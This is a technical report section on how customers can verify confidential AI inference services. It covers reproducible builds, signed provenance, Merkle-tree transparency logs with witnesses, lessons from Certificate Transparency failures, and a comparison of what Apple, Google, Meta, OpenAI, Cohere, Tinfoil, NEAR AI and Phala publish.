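dstack builds its operating system with Yocto, a toolkit for building Linux systems from source, inside a Docker container that keeps the build environment constant. *Computing measurements*, a guide for customers, goes through the process for an NVIDIA version of dstack 0.5.4.1:

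1. The rebuilder reads the build script, checks that it uses the expected version of the source, and runs it. The script produces the firmware, the kernel, an initial file system, a main disk image, and a file with the kernel's start-up options.
2. The rebuilder compiles a tool called dstack-mr, which repeats the measurements that a real machine would make as it starts.
3. The rebuilder gives the tool the new files and the settings of the provider's machine. In the guide, these include 24 virtual processors, 256 gibibytes of memory and one GPU.
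4. The tool prints four values, which the rebuilder compares with those in the server's signed report.

The values in the guide begin as follows:

| Register | What goes into it | First digits |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware | b24d3b24 |
| RTMR[0] | Virtual hardware, such as processors and memory | 24c15e08 |
| RTMR[1] | Kernel | 6e1afb74 |
| RTMR[2] | Kernel options and initial file system | 89e73ced |

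The kernel options recorded in RTMR[2] include the hash of the main disk image, so changing a file on the disk changes that register's value. zkSecurity (2025), a company that audited dstack, points out that the rebuilder doesn't need an Intel TDX machine for any of this.

As with AMD's launch digest, the expected values depend on the machine as well as the release. The guide lists the relevant settings, which include the number of GPUs, the amount of memory, and the version of QEMU, the program that starts the virtual machine. A provider therefore has to disclose these settings before anyone can check its measurements.

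The details are easy to get wrong. dstack's guide lists the initial file system under RTMR[2], but zkSecurity's description lists it under RTMR[1]. Later dstack release notes describe a faulty verifier whose stored results the developers had to discard. After they fixed it, the values it computed matched a running machine's byte for byte, a comparison that tests the verifier as well as the server.

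These four registers cover the operating system. dstack records the application in RTMR[3], including the hash of a file that lists the containers to run. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* found that the list could identify a container by a changeable label such as "latest". Anyone with access to the container store could then replace the container, and the machine would run the new one with the same attestation. Listing each container by its hash prevents this, and dstack's developers agreed to require it for production use. Even then, the attestation only identifies the container, and somebody still has to connect it to source code.

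Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a single configuration file that specifies the operating-system image, the containers and the root hash of the weights. The kernel options include the file's hash, and the machine checks the file against that hash at start-up. The measurement therefore changes if Tinfoil changes any of these entries.

### Trusting the build service instead

Much software does not produce an identical binary when rebuilt, so developers often publish signed build provenance, a statement from the service that ran the build. It gives the output's hash, the source repository and version, and the build instructions. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for such statements. A customer can check one in moments without compiling anything, even if every build gives a different hash.

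In exchange, the customer has to trust the build service. A false statement from the service, or from someone who stole its signing key, would look valid. The service could also truthfully sign a record of a compromised build. Dietrich and White recall, for example, that attackers hijacked the automated build of ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, and added a program that mined cryptocurrency.

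Provenance can also point to the wrong version of the source. The signed statement for release 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun listed the source version that had triggered the release process. That process then updated the version number in the source before publishing the package. One of Dietrich and White's rebuild tools used the source version listed in the statement and produced version 1.5.1.

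Tinfoil uses both methods. GitHub's build service compiles its software, computes the expected measurements and signs them, and Tinfoil publishes the result in a public log. Tinfoil (2025) acknowledges that customers rely on GitHub for the compilation. Its documentation also explains that the log shows which binary GitHub built but does not by itself prove that the binary matches the source. Tinfoil therefore makes its operating-system image reproducible, so an auditor can repeat the build and check GitHub's result.

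A third option is to run the build inside a TEE. *Attestable builds* (2025) presents a system that does this and produces evidence linking the binary to a particular snapshot of the source. *Verifying TEE Applications* reports that dstack already uses a similar method for its key server and network gateway. *Attestable builds* argues that reproducible builds often need time-consuming changes to existing build instructions, and *Verifying TEE Applications* calls them the gold standard but often too complex in practice. For a customer who already relies on a TEE to protect the prompt, building in a TEE replaces trust in an ordinary build service with further reliance on TEE hardware. This method doesn't help with NVIDIA's closed libraries, because the build would still start from binaries that outsiders cannot compile.

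## What does a public log of software releases add?

Suppose the provider in the running example has published the source code of release 12. Outsiders have rebuilt it and obtained the same measurement, and the provider has signed that measurement as the reference value. The provider then builds a second version that copies every prompt to a disk. It signs that version's measurement too and sends the signed value to a single customer. The customer's client finds a genuine chip, a valid signature and a matching measurement, so it sends the prompt. The outsiders who rebuilt release 12 don't notice, because nobody shows them the second version.

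Anyone who steals the provider's signing key, or forces the provider to use it, can do the same. In *Updatechain*, Halpin (2016) raised this concern about the court case between Apple and the FBI. According to Halpin, the FBI said it needed Apple's master signing key to install an update that would unlock an iPhone. It could then have used the key to send other users updates with back doors. A client with built-in reference values, such as jer and extro's, is harder to mislead, but its developers could still send one user a modified client.

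A transparency log is a public list of releases. Its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them without detection. The client accepts a release only if it comes with proof that it is in the log. Suppose a provider makes a second version of release 12 that copies users' prompts. The client will reject that version unless the provider adds it to the log, where anyone can see that release 12 has two versions and ask why.

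transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs, tells the story of a download service whose clients already verify a checksum before installing anything. The checksum doesn't help if the server gives some users a different program along with a checksum that matches it. A log helps because those users would be checking against the same list as everybody else.

### A log with eight releases

The provider may run the log itself, so outsiders need a way to catch it editing old entries. Most logs use a Merkle tree, the same kind of tree of hashes that protects blocks of weights on a disk. With eight releases, each release has its own hash in the bottom row, and each hash higher up combines the two below it:

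```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Changing release 3 would change h3, and therefore h34, h1234 and the root.

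A client that has release 3 and the signed root needs only three more hashes to confirm that the release is in the log: h4, h12 and h5678. It hashes the release to get h3 and then computes

$$h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678}).$$

If the result equals the signed root, the release is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. To fake one for a missing release, an attacker would have to break the hash function. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out rules that many later logs follow. It requires software to put a 0 byte in front of an entry and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

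A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose an outsider saved the root when the log had six releases. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator now sends h1234, h56 and h78. The outsider combines the first two and compares the result with the saved root, and then combines all three to get the new one:

$$\text{root}_6 = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{56}), \qquad \text{root}_8 = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, H(h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78})).$$

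If the operator had replaced release 3 in the meantime, no value of h1234 would fit both equations. The test works only if someone kept the old root. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* warns that without saved roots, an operator could recalculate the whole tree around an altered entry and nobody could tell.

Proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. An inclusion proof for a log with 1,048,576 entries ($2^{20}$) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A consistency proof for the same log needs at most 21 hashes.

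The client doesn't have to contact the log to check any of this. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a service that sends the entry's position, the hashes and the signed root along with its answer. An AI provider could send the same items with its attestation.

### Split views

These proofs do not catch a split view, in which the operator keeps two trees. It could show the targeted customer a tree that includes the prompt-copying version and show everyone else a tree without it. Both trees grow correctly, and every proof from either one is valid. Valsorda writes that a log with no defense against split views is "just a complicated signature algorithm".

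One defense is gossip, in which the log's users exchange signed roots. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed with the operator's key, are proof of cheating that anyone can check. Laurie and colleagues relied on gossip but left the exact method to a later document.

Gossip fails if the target can't communicate with anyone else. Dahlberg (2026) uses the Apple case as an example in *Follow up from weekly meet*, a message to developers of a log called Sigsum. The iPhone was isolated, so it could not have compared roots with other phones.

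Sigsum and other newer logs therefore use witnesses, independent parties that sign the log's root before any client sees it. The procedure is simple:

1. The operator sends the witness its new root, with a consistency proof from the last root that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof, signs the new root and stores it.
3. The operator attaches the witnesses' signatures to the root.
4. The client rejects any root without enough signatures.

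An honest witness that has signed one tree will not sign the other. Even an isolated phone can check the signatures, because it only needs the witnesses' public keys. Witnesses take few resources to run because they store just one root per log and do not read the entries. Monitors, which can be people or programs, read everything added to the log.

Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* explains that each client needs a policy, which lists the keys of the logs and witnesses it accepts and says how many witnesses must sign. Choosing that number takes some care. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses, clients require signatures from $c$ of them, and monitors require $m$. Any group of $c$ and any group of $m$ have at least

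$$c + m - n$$

witnesses in common. The operator can show clients and monitors different trees only if at least that many witnesses sign both. In an example from Valsorda, clients require three signatures out of ten, so monitors need eight for the groups to overlap at all.

Valsorda's demonstration log has three witnesses, run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Valsorda's own company, Geomys. Clients and monitors each require two witness signatures, so a split view needs only one dishonest witness. Geomys also runs the log, so it could in principle create a split view alone. If monitors required all three signatures, a split view would need two dishonest witnesses.

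Valsorda reports that collecting witnesses' signatures adds less than a second when the operator publishes a new root. Finding enough independent and reliable witnesses is harder. The Witness Network project now recruits them, but according to transparency.dev, TrustFabric's running witnesses are staging versions and the team is still preparing its production witness.

*Contour* (2017) proposes using Bitcoin instead. The operator puts the root of a tree of software releases into a Bitcoin transaction, so everyone who follows the blockchain sees the same root. Showing one user a different history would require deceiving that user about the blockchain. But the client has to obtain reliable information about Bitcoin, which is more work than checking two or three signatures.

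### Certificates for websites

Logs of this kind first came into wide use to protect websites. When a browser opens google.com, the site presents a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's public key. Browsers trust many authorities, and generally any of them can vouch for any site. An intruder who takes over one authority can therefore impersonate almost any site.

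This happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes their investigation of the breach for the Dutch government. The intruder issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar discovered the breach on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but missed one for google.com. On August 28 someone posted that certificate publicly. By then attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

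The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all. DigiNotar generally kept its records on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with those records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing. An AI provider's private record of what it has deployed would have the same weakness.

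Before Certificate Transparency, false certificates usually went unnoticed. Under this system, certificate authorities submit each certificate to public logs, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they did not request. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) credits the system with exposing several untrustworthy authorities, which browsers then stopped trusting. Dahlberg describes a case closer to the AI setting, in which someone intercepted the traffic of the chat service jabber.ru inside a data center. Monitoring the certificate logs would have revealed the interception much sooner, or forced the attacker to break into the virtual machine instead.

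The original design has a compromise that AI services do not need to copy. When an authority submits a certificate, the log immediately returns a signed timestamp, promising to add the certificate later, conventionally within 24 hours. Browsers check this timestamp but normally don't check for an inclusion proof. This let authorities issue certificates without waiting, but browsers have to trust the log operator to add them.

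The old logs also became expensive to run. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, replaced its old logs. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013, and its logs cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud fees. Each log's database held 7 to 10 terabytes, and people trying to read a whole log could overload it.

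The replacement stores the tree as tiles, fixed files of 256 hashes or certificates each. Any web server can deliver these files, and caches around the world can hold copies. The new logs also add a certificate to the tree before returning the timestamp, so the timestamp is no longer a promise to add it later. Let's Encrypt now operates only tile-based logs. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion*, on behalf of the Chrome team, dropping the rule that every certificate must use at least one log of the old type.

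Lower costs let smaller organizations run logs, which reduces reliance on any single log operator. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes a production log that IPng, a small network operator, started in July 2025.

The next step, Merkle Tree Certificates, puts the proof of logging in the certificate itself. An authority logs the certificates it issues, other parties co-sign the log, and the site sends the browser an inclusion proof, which shows that its certificate is in the log. In a trial by Chrome and Cloudflare covering 1,000 sites, the longest proof was 512 bytes, or 16 hashes (Valenta, *MTC experiment early results*). Google (2026) plans to bring in existing log operators in early 2027 and open a separate list of authorities for these certificates in the third quarter.

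### Logs of software

The programming language Go has one of the most complete systems for logging software releases. Google runs a service that downloads Go packages for developers and logs the name, version and hash of every release it handles. The standard download command checks an inclusion proof for each package, so developers are protected without doing anything and package authors don't have to manage keys. If an author changes the code of version 1.4 after its release, the new hash will not match the logged one and the command will reject the package. Independent services such as gopherwatch and Source Spotter can email authors when a new version appears under their name.

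Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a log called Rekor that records signatures, including the signed build statements that many Python and JavaScript packages now carry. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that a maintainer who watches Rekor can quickly spot a signature that someone else made in the project's name. In December 2025, years after developers began publishing signatures to Rekor, Trail of Bits was still preparing a tool for monitoring the log for production use and adapting it to a new version of the log.

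Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, built a log for APT, the package manager of Debian and Ubuntu. It records the source code, the binary and the maintainer responsible, and uses reproducible builds to check that the binary matches the source. Combining a log with reproducible builds suits an AI provider because the log gives rebuilders a full list of what to rebuild and makes a binary that nobody can reproduce easy to spot.

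Other systems extend the idea to devices and servers. Google logs the official system images of recent Pixel phones, and owners can choose to check that their phone is running a published image. Firmware logs do the same for a device's low-level software, and the installer can refuse an image that has no inclusion proof. Apple logs the software for its private AI servers.

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a working group of the internet standards body IETF, is developing a common format. A company signs a statement about a product and submits it to a log service. The service checks the statement against its rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. The log can also hold other kinds of statement, such as an auditor's finding about release 12, which the auditor could not quietly withdraw later.

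### Logs of models

A log can hold hashes of models in the same way. A developer who signs a model's manifest through Sigstore leaves an entry in Rekor, so outsiders can see every manifest signed under that identity.

A public log records which software the developer has released. To show what a provider serves, a log entry must be linked to the attestation. Tinfoil's log entries provide this link because they contain a measurement that covers both the model weights and the software.

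With a closed model, customers can't tell from a hash alone whether they are all getting the same files. They could find out by comparing hashes with each other, but few will. A public log would partly fix this. If every client requires the hash to be in a witnessed log under the model's name, the provider can't give one customer a smaller model without leaving a public entry. Outsiders could also see how often the provider changes the model, but not what changed.

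Each log entry should state the model's name, version and purpose, and the customer's client should check them. If entries contain only a hash and a signature, a provider that logs hundreds of experimental models could include a small model among them and privately tell one customer's client that the small model's hash belongs to the current production model. Nobody reading the log would see that claim.

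Valsorda calls designing the entry the most important part of setting up a log. An entry has to let monitors find everything that concerns them, but it is permanent, so it should not contain anything private or harmful. Valsorda's example log lists people's encryption keys and hides their email addresses with a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the operator can compute but anyone can check. A provider that makes special versions for particular customers could hide the customers' names in the same way, and each customer could still find all the entries made for it.

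### Catching a bad release takes a reader

A log does not stop a provider from releasing bad software. If the provider logs a version that copies users' prompts, clients will accept it immediately, and someone may notice only a week later. Unlike a false certificate, which an authority can revoke, a leaked prompt cannot be taken back. Clients could wait a day before accepting a new release to give monitors some time to inspect it, though this would also delay urgent security fixes.

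An inclusion proof also does not show what the software does. The attackers who hijacked the ultralytics build could have produced a release with a valid proof.

A website's owner can easily recognize a false certificate in a public log because it knows which certificates it requested. The provider of an AI service can likewise recognize a release that a thief signed with its key. But if the provider is dishonest, its customers are at risk, and they do not know which releases are legitimate. They can check automatically that each entry has public source code, that rebuilding that code produces the same software, and that no two releases share a version number. For anything else, they depend on reviewers.

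Even a victim that could recognize the problem at once may not be checking the log. Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission, apparently for internal tests. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders.

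Cloudflare operates certificate logs and sells monitoring, but it missed twelve log entries for unauthorized certificates over eighteen months. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes three failures: its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, it had no good way to filter the many alerts it received, and because of that noise it had not turned on alerts for all its domains. It then misjudged the first two reports from outsiders. Cloudflare found no evidence that the certificates had been misused. If a company with this much expertise can miss these entries, an AI provider's log with no designated monitor deserves little confidence.

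Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be in a log, but most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service do not, so Fina could have issued working certificates without logging them. DigiCert, another authority, says Chrome's policy will bar it from keeping public certificates out of the logs after June 1, 2026. That closes the gap only for authorities that Chrome trusts, so the rule would not have applied to Fina, which Microsoft trusted by default but Chrome did not.

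Old clients can also make a logging requirement ineffective. Google's *Certificate Transparency* describes apps that depend on a frozen list of approved logs. The list includes two "mimic" logs whose secret keys are public, so anyone can create a certificate that these apps will accept as logged. Google planned to break such apps temporarily, no earlier than July 2026, to warn developers it could not reach. An AI provider would face the same problem if it changed its log's key while customers still ran old clients.

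An inclusion proof shows that a release is in the log, but not that it is the latest one. A provider could serve release 9, which has a known security hole, with a valid proof. The client therefore also needs a minimum version, as it does for firmware. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based systems, describes a more general solution that combines the log with a second tree for looking up names, so that the operator can prove which entry is current for a given name. Valsorda is working on a related design that should be ready for production before the end of 2026.

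### When the log itself fails

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 certificate log failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which put the log permanently out of use.

| Failures | What happened | What it would mean for a log of AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The log promised to add certificates and never did | Clients accept a release that monitors never see |
| 5 | The log added certificates later than promised | Monitors see a release late |
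| 5 | The log was unavailable for several days | The provider can't log a new release |
| 4 | The operator signed conflicting roots | Clients and monitors may see different releases |
| 3 | One log lost data, one had an entry that did not match its tree, and one had its key compromised | Nobody can fully rely on the log's history |

Ayer traces the four cases of conflicting roots, which look like split views, to mistakes. One operator reused a production key for a test log, another connected a test log to the production system and damaged two logs, and a third botched a recovery. This is somewhat reassuring about the operators' honesty, but it also makes a conflicting root weaker evidence of an attack than it first seems, because an operator can plausibly blame an accident.

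The checks can detect a single wrong bit. In 2021, a program run by Ayer downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022, calculated the root, and found that it did not match the signed one. One bit in the hash of a single entry had flipped, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator couldn't repair the log, and browsers dropped it. A repair would have required either a certificate that produced the wrong hash, which nobody can find, or a second root for the same number of entries, which would itself have looked like cheating.

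Web users noticed nothing, because browsers require each certificate to carry timestamps from at least two logs. A certificate keeps working as long as one of those logs is still approved and the others were approved when they issued their timestamps.

Newer logs have problems as well. In July 2025, Cloudflare withdrew its application for a new tile-based log after Ayer found that tiles were missing (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, and replies). In April 2026, the certificate authority Sectigo repaired a corrupted index in one of its logs but then saw signs of corruption again (Stradling, 2026, *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*).

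Ayer recommends that logs return a timestamp only after storing the new root, keep their data in fixed files instead of a database, and use software that detects when two machines are writing with the same key. These measures would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the 23 failures.

An AI provider that uses a single log has no backup if that log fails. Clients that insist on a proof will then reject every new release, including security fixes, and the provider will be tempted to tell them to skip the check. Recording each release in two logs with different operators avoids this, as long as clients accept a proof from either log and monitors read both.

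## What do existing private AI services publish about their software and models?

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) combines attestation with a public log of software releases. Apple introduced it in 2024 to answer requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in the log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that an ordinary promise of privacy did not seem enough because a new version of a cloud service could start recording users' data by accident, and outside researchers would have no way to notice.

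Companies also have legal reasons to build private AI services, because a company that can't read its users' chats has much less to hand over in a lawsuit. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times has compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats.

Apple and its competitors built these services mainly to keep prompts secret, so they publish more about the software that could leak a prompt than about the model.

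### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for PCC:

- Stateless computation: a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterward.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical limits uphold the privacy promises, so they don't depend on staff following rules or on outside equipment such as load balancers, which spread requests across servers.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's own engineers have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
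- Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one person's data without attacking the whole system, which someone would probably detect.
- Verifiable transparency: researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the production servers run the same software.

Apple's servers use its own chips and a stripped-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. Apple left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so only a fixed set of audited logs and statistics can leave a server. A security processor called the Secure Enclave loads a list of programs that Apple has signed, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running. Apple says the server also can't compile new code while running, though some other AI serving software does this.

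Non-targetability makes some kinds of model substitution harder. The routing information does not identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. The load balancer therefore cannot choose servers based on who sent the request. It offers a small group of servers, and the device encrypts its request to those servers only. An operator could not use routing to send one journalist's requests to a server that gives worse answers. The software on the server can read the request, but Apple has to log that software. These protections would not stop Apple from giving everyone a smaller model during busy periods.

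### How Apple's transparency works

For each release, the process runs as follows:

1. Apple adds the measurements of all the release's code to an append-only log.
2. A server running the release sends the device an attestation with its measurements and public key.
3. The device looks for a logged release with the same measurements. If it finds one, it encrypts its request so that the server can read it.
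4. Apple publishes the release's binaries within 90 days of logging it, or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner.

A server running an unlogged version therefore receives no readable requests. However, devices can start using a release before outsiders have read its code. If Apple logs a release on March 1 and no relevant update comes out, it has until May 30 to publish the binaries. Until then, researchers can see that the release exists but may have only its measurements to study. If the release leaked data, devices could use it for up to 90 days before researchers discovered the problem. The delay makes it harder to prevent leaks, but has less effect on holding Apple accountable for them, because Apple could not remove the log entry without detection.

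Apple publishes binaries for every production release but source code for only some components. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists these components, which include the program that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the log rule, and the filter for logs leaving a server. Apple's license allows only limited use of this code.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that neither Apple nor Meta has fully reproducible builds. Outsiders therefore can't fully confirm that Apple's published source code produced its binaries. Researchers can still study the binaries that the servers run, so this is less serious than it would be for a service that published only source code. But binaries are harder to read, and an expert could more easily miss a hidden function. Apple has made the work somewhat easier by publishing the Secure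 Enclave's firmware and the boot loader unencrypted, which it had not done for any earlier platform.

Apple makes the chips, writes the server software, runs the service and writes the program on the user's device that checks all of this. Its announcements don't mention outside witnesses for the log. Without witnesses, researchers would have to catch a split view by comparing the log roots they receive.

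### The move to Google Cloud

Until June 2026, every PCC request ran on Apple's chips in data centers Apple controlled. Apple then began expanding the service to Google Cloud for its most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tasks where the model uses other software. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Apple's servers still run alongside Google's.

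According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple devices trust only PCC software that Apple has cryptographically approved, wherever the server is. So if Google installed different software on its own machines, they would no longer receive readable requests.

The hardware evidence now comes from other companies. Intel's TDX isolates the virtual machine, and NVIDIA's confidential computing protects the data on the GPU. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Google's Titan chip helps ensure that the machine started correctly. Each can serve as a root of trust, meaning hardware that a verifier has to accept without further proof.

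For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. If an attacker stole one vendor's signing key and forged a report, the other vendor's evidence would still not match. This is an improvement on services that rely on one chip maker. But Apple doesn't say in its announcement which vendors attest to which components. That matters because Google makes the Titan chip and also runs the data center, so evidence from Intel and NVIDIA would be more independent of the operator than evidence from Intel and Google.

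Apple's rule also concerns leaks. A component that could change which model answers, but could not send data out, might fall outside it.

The expansion also changes how much software outsiders need to inspect. The measurement of a confidential virtual machine normally excludes the operator's software beneath it, which is treated as untrusted. Apple instead measures everything from the firmware and the host's operating system up to the application, and applies its transparency rules to all of it, because secrets might still leak through side channels to privileged software outside the virtual machine. Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the host software for this purpose. Including the host software makes the trusted computing base larger, but users no longer depend entirely on the chip's isolation.

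Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, to reduce the risk that someone tampers with a machine before it is installed. The ledger can help show whose machine is answering, which ordinary attestation does not show. Apple calls the ledger cryptographically verifiable, but does not say whether the public can read it.

The changes are easier to see side by side:

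| | Apple's data centers | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own chips | Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| Root of trust | Apple's Secure Enclave | At least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data |
| Check on the machines | Apple inspects each server and issues a certificate for its keys | Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware |
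| Binaries | Apple publishes every production release | Apple promised in June 2026 to publish all of them |
| Source code | Some security components | Open-source host software |

Apple also promised an updated security guide later in 2026, along with research tools and access to live servers for researchers. It said the service would move gradually toward its full protections during a summer preview. Early users therefore lacked some of these protections, and the announcement does not list the missing ones.

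InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, asking what would happen if Google had to comply with a government request that Apple would have fought. Google could not make Apple's devices accept new software without Apple's approval. But Google physically controls the machines, so if a government ordered it to attack them, users would rely on the hardware protections.

### Google, Meta, OpenAI and Cohere

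Google also runs a private AI service, Private AI Compute, and Meta runs Private Processing, which provides AI features in WhatsApp. Both are in production, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Meta's is one of the five services that jer and extro found to tie the user's session to a key in the attestation. The open-source host software that Google developed with Apple is for PCC, so it doesn't show what Google publishes about Private AI Compute.

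OpenAI is at an earlier stage. On November 25, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman announced a test of a new service, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has given no date for a general release. OpenAI already offers eligible business customers Zero Data Retention, a promise not to keep their prompts or the model's responses. Private Inference is meant to prevent OpenAI from reading them even while the model is running.

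According to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's product page describes the service as combining confidential computing with strict, verifiable controls. Neither report says whether customers will be able to compare the software with published binaries or a public log. Without some such comparison, a customer could confirm that a measurement had stayed the same but not what the measured software did.

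OpenAI is pairing the service with Private Safety Processing, which scans for misuse without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while the company's earlier checks for these customers looked at each interaction separately. Because the scanning software processes what customers write, they need evidence about that software as well as the program that runs the model.

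Anthropic announced a different approach in September 2026. According to 凤凰网, business customers store their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automated monitoring sends its findings directly to the customers. This gives customers control of the stored records, but no evidence of which software or model handled a request.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service on September 16, 2026. Each customer gets a separate deployment of Cohere's models. The new version runs on Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, all in confidential mode. According to Cohere's Manoj Govindassamy, every answer comes with an attestation report covering the exact hardware, software and security policies (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

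Cohere has registered its reference values with Intel's verification service, which checks each confidential virtual machine against them as it starts. Passing this check shows that Cohere approved the configuration, but not that the software is harmless. Cohere plans to release its full serving stack as open source so that auditors can check whether it logs or leaks data. Until it does, they can't compare the reference values with the source code. Registering values with Intel also doesn't let outsiders see every version that Cohere has approved, as a public log would.

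Kerner could not determine whether the check happens once at startup or again for every request. The report attached to an answer could repeat evidence from when the machine started, unless it contains a new nonce from the customer.

### Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Phala

Several smaller companies publish more of their software than the large ones do. This may be partly because they mostly serve open models with open-source programs, so they have fewer secrets to protect. They also have less reputation to rely on.

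Tinfoil publishes its code on GitHub. According to its 2025 launch post, *Launch HN*, it records the hashes of its compiled programs in Sigstore's log. Tinfoil's *Private AI Built on Secure Hardware* describes client tools that run the checks automatically.

NEAR AI and Phala build on dstack, whose attestations include the hash of a file listing the containers to run. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry of services that use TEEs, reports that NEAR AI records each new hash on Base, a public blockchain. NEAR AI's customers can therefore compare the hash in their server's attestation with those on the blockchain. The blockchain provides some of the protection that witnesses give an ordinary log, but only to clients that check it.

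Once a day, the registry also checks the attestations each provider makes available. Customers therefore don't have to notice every change themselves, but a daily check could miss a version that ran for only an hour. The registry's favorable verdict on NEAR AI depends on the customer using a client that encrypts prompts all the way to the attested machine.

Phala passes requests through a gateway, a program in a TEE that forwards them to the machine running the model. Phala's *Private Inference* says every response comes with the identifier of a signed receipt. The customer can check the receipt's signature and its hash of the response against a new attestation from the gateway. This makes it hard to alter the response on its way to the customer without detection.

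A customer who checks only the receipt can tell which gateway delivered the reply but knows little about the model, which runs on a different machine. To learn about that machine, the customer has to follow a reference in the receipt to the evidence from the gateway's session with it. The client also needs its own list of accepted software hashes to check which release the gateway is running.

### The services compared

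The first table covers the larger companies. "Promised" means the company had announced something but not yet delivered it. "Not established" means the question is open, not that the company publishes nothing.

| | Apple PCC | Google Private AI Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing | OpenAI Private Inference | Cohere Model Vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source published | Some components | Not established | Not established | Not established | Promised for the full serving stack |
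| Binaries published | Yes, for Apple's own servers; promised for Google Cloud | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Reproducible build | Not fully | Not established | Not fully | Not established | Not established |
| Public log | Yes, for code | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established; Intel holds reference values |
| Outside witnesses | None announced | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
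| Checking by the client | Yes, automatic | Not established | Yes, with a key tied to the attestation | In limited testing; details not established | Yes, but possibly only of evidence from startup |
| Weights identified | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The smaller providers publish more about their software than the larger ones, and Tinfoil is the only one of the eight that clearly identifies its model weights by hash.

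| | Tinfoil | NEAR AI | Phala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source published | Yes | Yes, including configuration files | Yes, for the underlying dstack system |
| Binaries published | Hashes; files not established | Yes, as container images | Not established |
| Reproducible build | Operating-system image | dstack's operating system; serving software not established | dstack's operating system; serving software not established |
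| Public log | Yes, Sigstore | Yes, a blockchain | Not established |
| Outside witnesses | Not established | The blockchain's network serves a similar purpose | Not established |
| Checking by the client | Yes, automatic | Yes, with a suitable client | Yes, if the client has a list of accepted hashes |
| Weights identified | Yes, by hash | By name and number format in at least one case; hash not established | Not established |

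### What a user learns about the model

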